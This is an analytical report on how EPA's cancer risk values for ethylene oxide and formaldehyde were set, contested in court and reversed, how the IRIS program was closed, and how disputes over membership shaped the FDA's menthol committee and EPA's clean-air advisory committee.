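EPA's 2016 assessment linked a concentration of about 0.1 parts per trillion (0.0001 ppb) to an added cancer risk of 1 in 1,000,000, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Makes Clear Loper Bright Did Not End Deference* (2024). Risk rises in proportion to concentration, so the level for a risk of 1 in 100,000 is about 0.001 ppb. The 2.4 ppb value is about 2,400 times as high.

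The appeals court put the ratio of the Texas level to EPA's at about 3,000. This is consistent with EPA's figure of 0.1, which is rounded and could stand for anything from 0.05 to 0.15, giving a ratio between 1,600 and 4,800. Ratios of 4,000 and 24,000 also circulate. The 4,000 may come from using the Texas figure of 4 ppb without the childhood adjustment. The 24,000 comes from dividing the Texas level for a risk of 1 in 100,000 by EPA's level for a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, which exaggerates the gap tenfold.

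In 2006 EPA used a California estimate that was about 60 times lower than the 2016 value, according to *EPA Proposed Rescinding Ethylene Oxide Emissions Standards for Commercial Sterilizers* (Vargas, 2026). In a 2019 memorandum, EPA staff calculated how much lower the 2016 value could have been with other defensible choices. Another well-fitting model could have halved it, and a central estimate instead of the cautious upper limit could have cut it to a third. Together the two changes could have made it up to five times lower.

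| Estimate | Added lifetime risk at 1 ppb | Concentration for an added risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Used by EPA in 2006 | about 170 in a million | 0.06 ppb |
| EPA, 2016 | about 10,000 in a million | 0.001 ppb |
| EPA, 2016, with the less cautious choices | about 2,000 in a million | 0.005 ppb |
| Texas, 2020 | about 4 in a million | 2.4 ppb |

The uncertainty that EPA acknowledged in 2019 explains very little of the disagreement. Even the least cautious version of EPA's value is nearly 500 times the Texas value. The Texas value is about one-fortieth of the estimate EPA used in 2006, so adopting it would do much more than undo the 2016 change.

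### The scientific case for each value

Texas used EPA's model to calculate how many lymphoid cancer deaths to expect among the workers whose data EPA had used to build it. The model predicted significantly more deaths than had occurred. This is a natural test, because a model should reproduce the data it came from.

EPA answered that Texas had set its baseline death rate too high. People healthy enough to hold a job die less often than the general population, a pattern epidemiologists call the healthy worker effect. Texas had allowed for death rates 15 to 16 percent lower, but EPA calculated from the data that they were 22 to 28 percent lower. If general death rates implied 100 deaths, Texas would expect about 85 without any effect from the gas, and EPA would expect 72 to 78. The companies that challenged EPA's value in court did not address this point in their briefs.

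A second argument against EPA's value is based on the ethylene oxide already in people's bodies. Gut bacteria produce ethylene, which the liver converts to ethylene oxide, so everyone carries some, and smokers take in more. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group critical of EPA, argues in *Ethylene Oxide Final Rule* that EPA's risk level corresponds to less ethylene oxide than the human body makes. If so, the amount that drifts over from a sterilizer could be too small to distinguish from the natural variation between people. Companies also cited studies that found no link between ethylene oxide and lymphoid cancer in smokers.

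EPA replied that cigarette smoke contains many carcinogens and that those studies had not separated their effects. It accepted that a high, well-measured natural background would make the risk from small additions harder to assess, but said nobody could yet measure such low levels reliably. Natural production also doesn't show that a further dose is harmless, because a unit risk describes the effect of additional gas, and the workers who had little exposure on the job were making ethylene oxide in their bodies too. But natural production does make it unlikely that anyone will ever confirm EPA's slope by observing people who breathe 0.001 ppb.

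EPA's best argument is that the Texas line doesn't fit the low-exposure data, which are the most relevant to neighbors. The other models EPA tried all showed a steeper rise at low exposures. Texas published an adjusted graph on which its line appeared to fit the data, but EPA pointed out that Texas had moved the line upward. On the adjusted graph, a person with no added exposure had twice the normal risk of cancer, which cannot be right.

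Companies objected that EPA's steep initial slope was biologically implausible and that the agency's scientists had been "simply eyeballing" the graph. EPA responded that the risk from many workplace carcinogens also levels off at higher exposures, and that it had used the graphs alongside the statistical measures. EPA's reliance on fit at low exposures is reasonable because the value is meant for estimating risk at those exposures. However, there are fewer cancers among lightly exposed workers, so that part of the line is more sensitive to chance.

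In 2023 Texas also asked the National Academies, which advise US governments on science, to review its assessment. The trade publication Inside EPA seems to have expected that the review could challenge EPA's value, judging by its headline, *TCEQ Seeks NAS Review Of EtO Assessment, In Challenge To IRIS Values* (2023). But the committee found serious faults in the state's work.

The National Academies committee said Texas had used inadequate criteria to choose and check its model. Texas had relied partly on 25 cancer deaths not reported in the peer-reviewed literature, and had compared workers with general population rates despite the healthy worker effect. The committee recommended flexible, curved models, chosen for how well they fit the data at the lowest exposures. It also rejected Texas's reasoning for excluding breast cancer, because comparisons among the sterilization workers showed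 a significant rise in breast cancer with exposure.

The committee did agree with Texas's choice of human data and its childhood adjustment. It also supported the state's conclusion that ethylene oxide produced in the body may not affect the dose-response curve for inhaled ethylene oxide, so Texas had not relied on natural production to reach its low value. The committee did not review EPA's assessment or propose its own value, so its criticism weakens the Texas value more than it confirms EPA's. But its advice to prioritize fit at the lowest exposures is close to what EPA said it had done.

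### The value in rules and in court

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants in stages. The agency first sets limits based on what well-controlled plants can achieve. Within eight years, it must check whether the remaining risk is acceptable and tighten the limits if it is not. It must also review the available technology at least every eight years. The unit risk matters most in the check on remaining risk, where it can act much like a regulatory cutoff.

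EPA used the 2016 value in a 2020 rule for chemical plants. It concluded that the highest lifetime cancer risk from ethylene oxide near these plants was four times what it generally considers acceptable, and tightened the limits. With the Texas value, the estimated risk from the same exposures would have been about one six-hundredth of the acceptable level. Even a value one-fifth of EPA's would have put the highest risk at 0.8 of the acceptable level, so the companies could have undermined the finding without showing that the Texas value was right.

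The chemical maker Huntsman Petrochemical and the American Chemistry Council asked EPA to reconsider, citing the Texas assessment. Texas had finished it in May 2020, after public comment on the rule had closed, so EPA reopened the question in 2022 and took more comments. It rejected the Texas value that December. Desikan (2022), writing for the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists in *EPA Rejects Industry Attempt to Downplay Ethylene Oxide Harms*, dates the joint effort by Texas and the industry to 2019.

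In August 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, unanimously upheld EPA's use of its own value. The judges gave EPA an "extreme degree of deference" on statistics and asked only whether it had explained each choice rationally. They did not decide which estimate was closer to the truth, and Judge Garcia wrote that the companies' approach and the Texas model "may have advantages". EPA's long record of replies protected its value, because the companies could not identify any issue they had raised during the rulemaking that the agency had left unanswered. The same deference might help a later EPA defend a different value if it explained the change equally well.

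This history partly supports the idea that a number attracts more pressure the more directly it affects decisions. Companies had criticized the assessment for years before 2016, but the rival Texas value and the lawsuits came once EPA was using the number in rules. The timing is partly procedural, because a company cannot challenge an IRIS value in court until EPA uses it. The 2016 value was also so much higher than the previous one that it would probably have drawn more opposition anyway.

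### The sterilizer rule and its reversal

EPA had already reviewed the remaining risk from sterilizers in 2006. Using the California estimate, it found that the 1994 limits protected public health with an ample margin of safety and left them unchanged. Under the 2016 value, a plant with unchanged emissions posed about 60 times the risk EPA had previously calculated. The agency therefore decided to review the risk again, and in April 2024 it issued much stricter limits. For example, sterilizers that used at least 30 tons of the gas a year had to remove 99.99 percent of it from the vents of their sterilization chambers.

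EPA expected the rule to cut sterilizers' emissions by 90 percent. According to EPA figures cited in *EPA Bows to Corporate Polluters, Abandons Duty to Protect Public*, a statement from the environmental law group Earthjustice, the number of people exposed to unacceptable cancer risks would fall by 92 percent. In June 2024 the sterilizers' trade association and several environmental groups filed separate lawsuits over the rule. The court later paused both cases while a new administration reconsidered the rule.

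In July 2025 President Trump gave certain sterilizers two more years to comply with new ethylene oxide rules (Kann, 2025, *Trump extends time for ethylene oxide facilities to comply with new rules*). The Biden White House had also expected some exemptions, and said in 2024 that extra time would be appropriate for a medical-device sterilizer trying in good faith to comply (American Hospital Association, 2024, *EPA issues final rule ethylene oxide emissions*). Lipton and Joselow (2026) found in *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* that the exemptions under Trump extended to other industries and clean-air rules, and covered 202 facilities in total. One was a warehouse near Richmond, Virginia, that accidentally released a large plume of carcinogenic gas nine months after receiving its exemption.

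An exemption suspends the regulatory consequences of the cancer estimate without changing the estimate itself. The argument for it is that sterile equipment could run short, and a shortage could also cause deaths. This risk management argument could justify more time to comply or weaker limits even if EPA's value were exactly right.

In March 2026 EPA proposed to remove the risk-based limits in its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), mainly because it now reads the Clean Air Act as allowing only one risk review for each type of plant. Sterilizers had theirs in 2006. Under this reading, EPA could not conduct another discretionary risk review for a type of plant that had already had one, even if new evidence showed a pollutant to be more harmful. It could still tighten limits through the regular technology reviews.

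The 2006 record complicates this position. Some commenters wanted EPA to account for homes that people might later build near the plants. EPA declined, saying in part that it could revisit any rule if sufficient evidence emerged. The agency now says it was referring to its general power to revise rules through technology reviews.

EPA's second reason is that the 2016 value is too uncertain to use in setting limits. It cites the possible fivefold reduction described in the 2019 memorandum, but that figure came from calculations in the assessment that EPA had already defended in court. The agency also says that new evidence has emerged, but concedes that it is "not entirely clear" how many new studies or methods there are. It asked the public for data on worker exposures, smoking and ethylene oxide produced in the body, and said it would consider comments on the Texas value. The proposal does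 not adopt that value or any other replacement.

The proposal would also make continuous emissions monitoring optional and drop a national requirement to enclose the areas where gas can leak. EPA estimated that the changes together would save about $43 million a year and add 7.8 tons of annual emissions compared with the 2024 rule. That is roughly $5.5 million saved per additional ton. EPA did not estimate the illness those tons would cause, citing limits in data and methods. Any such estimate would depend heavily on the unit risk used.

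The sterilizers' trade association, EOSA (2026), supported the proposal and called EPA's earlier reliance on the 2016 value "both legally and technically unsound". Health and environmental groups told EPA that finalizing the proposal would be unlawful (Earthjustice, *Comments of Public Health and Environmental Organizations*, 2026). Two environmental organizations argued in a lawsuit that many plants already had the technology to meet the 2024 standards (Chemical Processing, *EPA Ethylene Oxide Rollback Draws Industry Support, Environmental Pushback*). EPA's data give this argument some support, since half of the facilities already removed 99.9 percent of the gas vented from the rooms where sterilized products air out.

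Public comment closed on May 15, 2026, and EPA appears not to have issued a final rule by early December. The 2024 rule had required most sterilizers to comply by April 2026. Those with an exemption now have until April 2028 and must meet only the older standards until then.

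## Formaldehyde and the closing of EPA's toxicity program

EPA defended its ethylene oxide value for years before turning against it, but it reversed itself on formaldehyde in eleven months. In January 2025 the agency published a finding that relied on toxicity values from its IRIS program, and that December it proposed to drop those values. By spring 2026 it had effectively closed the program.

Formaldehyde is a colorless gas with a strong smell. Companies in the United States make or import 1 to 5 billion pounds of it a year for composite wood, plastics, paints and many other products. Car exhaust and forest fires also release it, and the human body produces some. Breathing it briefly can irritate the eyes and nose. Long-term exposure can cause cancer of the nasopharynx, the part of the throat behind the nose, and IRIS concluded that it also causes myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer.

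### From early draft to final value

The assessment took more than a decade. The National Academies reviewed an early draft in 2011, according to *Comments from Scientists, Academics, and Clinicians* (Axelrad, Joglekar et al., 2026), in which a group of scientists and clinicians opposed the later reversal. In April 2022, EPA published the draft that led to the final values, and a new National Academies committee reported on it in August 2023.

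The 2023 committee called EPA's choice of a cancer value "appropriate and acceptable". It was more critical of some of the work on other illnesses. As a test case, it retraced EPA's evaluation of a 1984 survey of mobile-home residents and could not fully reproduce the agency's steps.

EPA finished the assessment in August 2024. Its unit risk, adjusted for childhood exposure, was 1.1 in 100,000 for each microgram of formaldehyde per cubic meter of air, and covered only nasopharyngeal cancer. EPA's scientists had also calculated a risk of myeloid leukemia, but left it out of the final number after internal disputes about how certain it was. ProPublica reported that the average lifetime cancer risk from formaldehyde in outdoor air is 20 times EPA's goal of one in a million without leukemia, and 77 times with it. The final number, which industry considered too strict, therefore omitted about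 three quarters of the risk EPA's scientists had estimated.

### Whether a small dose carries a small risk

Using a unit risk means assuming that the added risk is proportional to exposure down to zero. The argument for this linear approach is that formaldehyde reacts directly with DNA. If a single molecule can start a mutation, halving the number of molecules halves the chance of a mutation but never eliminates it. EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines call for a linear approach when a chemical causes mutations directly, and as the default when the evidence doesn't establish how a chemical causes cancer.

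The rival theory attributes the cancer to repeated damage and regrowth. High concentrations of formaldehyde kill cells in the lining of the nose, and the surviving cells divide rapidly to replace them. Over years, this can produce a tumor. Concentrations too low to kill cells cause no extra division, so on this theory the cancer risk below that threshold is zero or negligible. The World Health Organization took this view in 2010. It noted that cell division in rats' noses increased at 2.5 milligrams per cubic meter but not at 1.25 (about 1 part per million, or ppm), and that studies of people had found no excess of nasopharyngeal cancer at average exposures up to 1.25 milligrams per cubic meter.

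Experiments with other irritants suggest that cell death alone is not enough to cause nasal cancer. Glutaraldehyde, a related chemical, damages rats' noses in much the same way, but rats that breathed it for 24 months developed no nasal tumors. Rats that breathed formaldehyde developed them after a little more than 12 months. Glutaraldehyde kills cells more effectively than formaldehyde but is less effective at causing mutations. IRIS concluded that formaldehyde contributes to cancer both by causing mutations and by killing cells, because the regrowth that follows multiplies the mutated cells.

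If that is right, a given amount of formaldehyde may well do less harm at concentrations too low to kill cells, and extrapolating in a straight line from higher exposures could overstate the risk. This would not show that low exposures carry no risk, and IRIS also reported chromosome damage at exposures well below those that kill cells, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold set by cell death.

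The choice between the two theories makes an enormous difference to the exposure a regulator can accept. EPA now proposes to treat 0.3 ppm, or about 370 micrograms per cubic meter, as protective against cancer. With the 2024 unit risk, a person who breathed that concentration for a lifetime would have an added risk of:

370 × 1.1 in 100,000 ≈ 4 in 1,000

Someone who breathed formaldehyde only at work, for 8 hours a day and 250 days a year over 40 years, would be exposed to about an eighth as much. Without the childhood adjustment, the added risk would be roughly 3 in 10,000. Under the linear approach, keeping the lifetime risk to 1 in 100,000 would mean limiting continuous exposure to about 0.0007 ppm, about 1/400 of the level EPA now considers safe.

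### What EPA proposed in December 2025

The proposal, EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025), changes the limit for short exposures and then uses it for long ones as well. To set a limit for short exposures, EPA takes a concentration at which experiments found little or no effect and divides it by an uncertainty factor, which allows for people who are more sensitive than the volunteers:

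2024 evaluation: 0.5 ppm ÷ 3 ≈ 0.17 ppm

2025 proposal: 0.3 ppm ÷ 1 = 0.3 ppm

The starting concentration fell, but the acceptable level nearly doubled. The attorneys general of twelve states, including New York and California, and the District of Columbia (2026) complained that readers unfamiliar with these calculations could easily think EPA was tightening the limit.

The second, more important change is that EPA would stop using both IRIS values, the unit risk and a reference concentration, an estimate of how much people can breathe over a lifetime without developing noncancer illnesses. EPA argues that sensory irritation starts at lower concentrations than the damage that leads to cancer, so a limit that prevents irritation will prevent all the other harms too.

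EPA's figures imply that recycling workers have a typical short-term exposure of about 0.22 ppm, which is above the old limit and below the new one. At the 95th percentile, exposure is about 0.59 ppm, nearly twice the new limit. EPA nonetheless lists recycling among five uses in which breathing formaldehyde at work would no longer contribute to an unreasonable risk. All five would still contribute through skin contact, which limits the practical effect of the change. EPA also kept its overall finding that formaldehyde presents an unreasonable risk, to which 58 of 63 uses contributed in the 2024 evaluation.

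EPA has some support for removing the uncertainty factor. The Human Studies Review Board, which advises it on experiments with human volunteers, said that a limit based on irritation did not need one. Irritation happens where the gas touches the eyes and nose, so differences in how people's bodies process a chemical matter little. The board also noted that young people are more sensitive to irritation than older people, which makes young volunteers suitable to test. Another EPA panel, the Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, suggested a factor of either 1, which is the same as having no factor, or 3, which was the old factor.

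The experiments give less support to a limit of 0.3 ppm with no margin. In a 2013 study, especially sensitive men reported more irritation when they breathed 0.3 ppm with short peaks of 0.6 ppm, and workplace concentrations are likely to fluctuate too. EPA's own table of results also shows that one of its four key studies found an effect at a constant concentration below 0.5 ppm, although EPA states that none found any at or below that level. In that 1983 study, people who breathed 0.24 or 0.4 ppm felt no discomfort for two hours, then reported some during the next three. This result also counts against EPA's argument that irritation depends on the concentration and hardly at all on the length of exposure.

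Long-term studies point to even lower levels. Axelrad and colleagues note that IRIS had used starting concentrations of 0.066 ppm for abnormal changes in the airway lining and 0.017 ppm for reduced lung function in children. The lung function figure is about one-eighteenth of EPA's new figure.

### Two sets of reviewers

EPA presented the change as a correction that its own reviewers had asked for. The chemicals committee, which met in May 2024, had indeed written in its report that the unit risk "should not be used" for this evaluation, and that most of the information presented at its meeting favored a threshold. EPA added that the National Academies committee had not independently assessed the hazard or recommended other values, whereas EPA had asked the two advisory panels to examine the studies critically.

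But the chemicals committee was split. The attorneys general point out that the committee also wrote in its report that EPA had "appropriately followed" its cancer guidelines in using the linear approach. Axelrad and colleagues add that EPA had not asked the committee to review how formaldehyde causes cancer, that many of the committee's statements on the subject lacked citations, and that some members had ties to the American Chemistry Council.

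The National Academies review deserves more weight on the cancer question because that committee examined IRIS's full analysis and reached a consensus. EPA has stronger support on the uncertainty factor, since both of its panels favored a figure lower than the usual 10. EPA declined to seek a new peer review, saying that the proposal carried out earlier recommendations. But the chemicals committee had said only that EPA "could consider" using an irritation-based limit to protect against cancer. Neither panel had reviewed the combination that EPA eventually chose, a limit of 0.3 ppm with no uncertainty factor and no separate cancer value.

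All the scientific studies and reviews that EPA cites for the change were available before its January 2025 finding, but the agency had new leadership by the time it proposed the change. ProPublica reported that in 2022 Lynn Dekleva, then a senior director at the American Chemistry Council, wrote to an EPA scientist in favor of the threshold approach. EPA considered and rejected the approach, and the National Academies supported that decision. In August 2024 the agency said it was "not aware of any evidence" that preventing short-term irritation would prevent chronic illness. By December 2025 Dekleva was a senior official in the EPA office that proposed the threshold approach. Nancy Beck, who had also worked for the council, ran the office and signed the notice.

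EPA told ProPublica that both officials had obtained ethics advice approving their work on formaldehyde. It said the evaluation did not count as a matter involving specific parties, because many manufacturers in many industries make or use the chemical. That may satisfy the ethics rules, but it does not make the officials neutral judges of an argument that one of them had made on industry's behalf. Their background is also not evidence against the threshold theory, which the World Health Organization had accepted independently.

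The council's formaldehyde panel welcomed the change, according to Woodworking Network's *EPA releases updated draft risk calculation for Formaldehyde*. The wood industry backed the new inhalation analysis in the American Wood Council's *EPA Changes Course on Formaldehyde Risk Analysis*, though it had concerns about how EPA assessed skin contact. The attorneys general asked EPA to withdraw the whole proposal. They argued that EPA's regulations allow it to revise a finished evaluation in this way only to protect health or the environment, and that a weaker limit does neither. In September 2025, EPA had proposed amending those regulations.

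### A number that excludes cost

EPA evaluated formaldehyde under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main federal law on industrial chemicals. The law separates assessing risk from regulating it, much as the National Research Council recommended in 1983. EPA must first decide, without considering costs, whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If the agency finds such a risk, it must write a rule that removes it.

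The safe level therefore works much like a regulatory cutoff, but EPA does no cost-benefit analysis when setting it. A manufacturer that thinks regulation will be too expensive has to argue that the chemical is less harmful, because cost cannot change the finding. This probably directs more of the opposition at the science. Cost is still a large part of the industry's concern, and the American Chemistry Council maintains that replacing formaldehyde would often mean worse products or significantly higher costs, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA's Formaldehyde U-Turn Sparks Battle Over Science and Safety*. The stakes are higher because a final federal rule prevents states from issuing their own protections against the same chemical.

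Costs become relevant again when EPA writes the rule, because it must then publish the rule's costs and benefits. The attorneys general warn that without a unit risk, EPA will be unable to count the cancers the rule would prevent. As an invented example, suppose a rule halved the exposure of 100,000 workers from 0.2 ppm to 0.1 ppm over their careers. By the rough calculation above, the 2024 unit risk implies about ten fewer cancers. If EPA instead assumed a threshold of 0.3 ppm, it would count no prevented cancers, and the rule's costs would appear to bring no cancer benefit.

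Public comment on the proposal closed on February 2, 2026. By then EPA had missed a January 5 deadline to propose a rule. On July 13 it convened a panel to hear from small businesses that the rule would affect, according to EPA's *SBAR Panel* page. As of September 25, that page listed neither a completion date for the panel nor a proposed rule. EPA now seems very unlikely to meet the legal deadline of January 4, 2027 for a final rule. It also appears not to have finalized the new risk figures.

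### How IRIS ended

EPA created IRIS in 1985 as an internal database to stop its offices from using inconsistent toxicity values. For the first decade, those offices drafted the entries, and working groups from across the agency agreed on a common position. In 1996 EPA moved the work to its research office and added outside peer review and public comment.

The number of reviews grew as complaints increased. In 2004 the White House budget office began coordinating other parts of the government's reviews of IRIS assessments, much as it does for regulations. EPA took back the coordination in 2009 under a new 13-step process. IRIS eventually assessed more than 500 chemicals.

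Congress never passed a law establishing IRIS. Project 2025, a policy plan that the Heritage Foundation published for a new Republican administration, called for abolishing the program and blamed it for "billions in economic costs". In 2025 Republicans in Congress introduced industry-backed bills that would have barred EPA from using IRIS assessments in rules, permits and enforcement. Neither chamber voted on them.

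The administration reassigned most of the program's staff during an agency reorganization, without needing the bills. ProPublica found that by October 2025 only 8 of the 55 scientists who had worked on recent assessments were still in their jobs. EPA also held back a finished IRIS report on PFNA, one of the long-lasting "forever chemicals". The formaldehyde proposal appears to have been the first time the agency rejected IRIS values in an evaluation under TSCA. The National Law Review called this a "sea-change" from effectively using them by default.

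EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi (2026), formally ended the program in a memo of April 27, 2026. He returned toxicity assessment to the offices that write regulations. He also told every office that had used IRIS values in past decisions to review that use and decide whether changes were warranted, and encouraged outside users to do the same. Existing assessments would remain public.

The memo does not repeal anything, and EPA told ProPublica that any change to a permit or standard would still have to go through a process with public participation. But Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for EPA, chemical companies and environmental groups, said that a company could now cite the memo to contest any limit based on an IRIS value. Such limits are common outside EPA. Washington State's regulations, for example, name IRIS as the preferred source of toxicity values for deciding whether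 a contaminated site needs cleanup, and Illinois uses IRIS assessments to classify air pollutants as carcinogens.

Before he joined the agency, Fotouhi represented companies accused of causing toxic pollution. One former client, Medline, uses ethylene oxide, and the memo cites IRIS's ethylene oxide value as an example of excessive caution. EPA said he had met all his ethics obligations.

### Which criticisms independent reviewers shared

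Scientists with no stake in the outcome supported some of the complaints about IRIS. More than a decade ago, the National Academies criticized the organization, length and clarity of its assessments. They later reported "significant progress" on these problems. The 2023 committee had trouble retracing EPA's steps, which suggests that the program had not entirely solved them.

Reviewers also had doubts about the evidence on formaldehyde's effects other than cancer. The Human Studies Review Board did not support using studies like the mobile home survey to derive a precise limit. The chemicals committee objected that some of the studies relied on self-reported questionnaires and had not ruled out other causes of the symptoms. These criticisms would justify revising the reference concentration, but they do not concern the cancer value.

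The National Academies did not accept the industry's main scientific objection, that EPA should have used a threshold for cancer. Its 2023 review also does not fit the memo's suggestion that IRIS paid too little attention to how chemicals cause harm. An appendix to the formaldehyde assessment has more than 100 pages on genetic damage alone, and the committee found that EPA had used up-to-date methods to combine the evidence on how the tumors arise.

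The memo's broadest criticism is that IRIS compounded cautious assumptions. The arithmetic is sound, since four assumptions that each overstate a risk threefold would together overstate it 81-fold. But how far this happened depends on the chemical. For formaldehyde, leaving out leukemia lowered the risk estimate. The memo's call for a review of every past use of IRIS values rests on a general argument and one worked example, ethylene oxide.

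It also argues that the offices that write rules should make the policy choices inside an assessment, because different laws call for different degrees of caution. The National Research Council's 1983 committee accepted that assessments involve such choices, but it wanted common guidelines to govern them. The formaldehyde proposal did not mention EPA's cancer guidelines. If each office now makes its own assessments, the agency could again have several values for the same chemical.

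## Fights over who sits on US advisory committees

EPA's own scientists wrote the ethylene oxide and formaldehyde values, and outsiders reviewed them. Other numbers in US regulation depend more directly on committees of outside scientists, who serve part-time and can usually be replaced by an agency head. Anyone who expects an unwelcome answer from such a committee can try to change its members. Tobacco companies tried this in court in 2011. Three administrations in a row have dismissed scientists who advised EPA on air pollution.

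### What the law asks of a committee

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most committees of outsiders that advise the US government. It requires agencies to choose members so that each committee is "fairly balanced" in its points of view, and to protect the committee's advice from undue influence by special interests or the agency itself. Meetings are normally open, and the public can inspect the records. Separate ethics laws cover conflicts of interest. Most scientists on these committees count as temporary government employees, so they need a waiver from the agency to work on a matter in which they have a financial stake.

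The Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't define balance. A committee on air pollution could be balanced between industry and environmental groups, between toxicologists and statisticians, or between scientists who find the evidence strong and scientists who find it weak. The advocacy group Public Citizen argued in the tobacco case that the Act doesn't let courts assess members' scientific views. Conflicts of interest are easier to prove than imbalance because there are records of payments.

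### The menthol report

In 2009 Congress banned most flavors in cigarettes but left menthol legal. It told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to set up a twelve-member committee, which had to report on menthol within a year. Nine members could vote, and the other three were non-voting representatives of the tobacco industry. Congress barred the voting members from taking money from tobacco companies while they served and for 18 months beforehand, but set no similar limit on money from the companies' opponents.

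The Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee concluded in its March 2011 report that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. It estimated that by 2020 menthol cigarettes would have led about 2.3 million people to start smoking who otherwise would not have, and caused about 17,000 additional premature deaths. The number of deaths is much smaller because smoking usually takes decades to kill.

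Those figures came from a simulation that followed the US population twice, once with menthol cigarettes on sale and once without. With menthol on sale, people who experimented were more likely to become regular smokers, and regular smokers were less likely to quit. The committee did not find that menthol cigarettes harm individual smokers more than non-menthol ones do, so the extra deaths came entirely from the extra smokers.

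The result therefore depends on a few behavioral rates. As an invented example, suppose 500,000 teenagers a year try menthol cigarettes and 40 percent of them become regular smokers, compared with 30 percent if they had tried ordinary cigarettes. Menthol then adds 50,000 smokers a year. If the true difference is 2 percentage points instead of 10, it adds only 10,000. The industry maintained that there was no meaningful difference. That same month, the non-voting industry representatives on TPSAC submitted to the FDA *The Industry Menthol Report* (2011), subtitled "No Disproportionate Impact on Public Health".

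### The companies' lawsuit

Lorillard and R.J. Reynolds, two large makers of menthol cigarettes, had sued in February 2011, before the report was finished. They objected to three voting members who had worked as paid expert witnesses against tobacco companies and as consultants to makers of quit-smoking products. One was the committee's chair, the epidemiologist Jonathan Samet.

The tobacco companies won in July 2014, when federal district judge Richard Leon ruled in *Lorillard Inc v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (Leon, 2014) that three members of the FDA's tobacco advisory committee had conflicts of interest and that their work also created the appearance of conflicts. He called the committee's menthol report "at a minimum, suspect, and, at worst, untrustworthy", as Cormier and Clissold (2014) recount in *Court Finds Three Appointments Tainted the FDA’s Tobacco Products Scientific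 Advisory Committee*. He ordered the FDA to reconstitute the committee and barred it from using the report. Four members had resigned or been removed by the time an appeals court ruled, according to Medical Xpress (2016).

In January 2016 the D.C. Circuit unanimously threw out the case, *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA*, because the companies lacked standing, the requirement that anyone who sues must show a concrete injury. It did not decide whether the three scientists had conflicts of interest. The companies had claimed three injuries: a greater risk of unfavorable regulation, the scientists' access to confidential company information, and a report shaped to support the scientists' testimony in other cases. Judge Stephen Williams called the risks they described "too remote and uncertain".

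Business lawyers thought the decision went too far. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported the companies, said that blocking such suits would end nearly all meaningful court enforcement of the laws on impartial advice. In Myers (2016), *In Victory for Health, Appellate Court Overturns Misguided Ruling*, Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids welcomed the decision because it freed the FDA to use the report. The foundation's concern is reasonable, because if a company cannot sue until the agency acts on the advice, a badly chosen committee may influence the agency for years before a court looks at it. But a company that could sue over each appointment could stall a committee before it gave any advice.

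In 2013 the FDA published its own evaluation, which concluded that menthol cigarettes probably pose a greater public health risk than other cigarettes. This is some evidence that the three disputed scientists had not determined the committee's main conclusion, although it doesn't confirm the figure of 17,000 deaths. The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022 and sent a final version to the White House in 2023. The Biden administration never issued it, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. The lawsuit had kept the committee's report out of use for 18 months, a small part of the overall delay.

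### The clean-air committee

The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) has a stronger position than the menthol committee, whose advice the FDA was free to reject. Its subjects include fine particles, which are smaller than 2.5 micrometers and come from sources such as coal-fired power plants and car exhaust. These particles can pass through the lungs into the bloodstream, and researchers have linked them to heart disease, lung disease and early death.

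The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit fine particles to a level that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety. Every five years, EPA must thoroughly review the science and the limit, and the seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) must recommend any changes. EPA's Administrator makes the decision but must explain any important departure from the committee's advice.

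The D.C. Circuit enforced that duty to explain in 2009, when it sent back EPA's 2006 decision to keep an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic meter of air. The committee had recommended 13 to 14, and the court found that EPA had not adequately justified its decision. A lawyer writing for Mondaq went so far as to call agreement with the committee "both a necessary and sufficient condition to surviving judicial review", and suggested that this is why membership has become a political prize.

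EPA cannot consider cost in this decision, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001, but a lower limit can be very expensive. States with areas that exceed it have to write plans to cut pollution, and builders face stricter permit requirements. As with formaldehyde, an industry worried about the expense has to argue about the science or about who interprets it.

The science also leaves a lot to interpret. Nobody has found a concentration of fine particles below which harm stops, so committee members have to judge the lowest concentration at which the evidence of harm is still convincing and how much safety margin to add.

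### Two panels in the same month

In October 2017 EPA's Administrator, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees. A year later EPA disbanded a panel of 20 specialists that had been helping CASAC review particle pollution. That left CASAC's seven members to cover subjects ranging from atmospheric chemistry to heart disease, and the committee acknowledged in writing that it lacked expertise in key disciplines.

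Members of the disbanded panel kept working. In December 2018 they sent the committee a critique of EPA's draft science assessment and asked for Pruitt's memo on grants to be withdrawn (Former members of the CASAC Particulate Matter Review Panel, 2018). They met again in October 2019, exactly a year after their dismissal. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which wanted tighter limits but had not picked the panel, hosted the meeting. The Union of Concerned Scientists membership list for the panel shows 15 scientists from universities, one from a research institute, three with backgrounds in state or regional air agencies, and one who had retired from the electric power industry's research institute.

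The annual soot limit was then 12 micrograms per cubic meter. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Air Pollution Experts Say Current Standards Must Be Strengthened* (2019) reports that the panel unanimously judged it too lenient. The panel favored a limit between 8 and 10, as its chair, Christopher Frey, had indicated in Reilly (2019), *Indy Science Panel Touts Tougher Soot Standards, Hopes Courts Will Help*. Reilly (2019) reported that later that month the official committee, led by the risk analyst Tony Cox, split 4–2 in favor of keeping 12.

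Both groups reviewed drafts of the same EPA documents. They disagreed mostly about epidemiology. Epidemiologists compare death rates among places or people with different exposures and try to correct for other differences, such as income and smoking. The committee's majority thought substantial uncertainty remained about the link between particles and death or serious illness. The minority pointed to studies that found harm in places already below the limit, and to others that still found harm after excluding everyone exposed to more than 12. These findings counter the objection that heavily polluted places produce the whole effect, but they do not rule out an uncorrected difference between cleaner and dirtier places, which was closer to the majority's concern.

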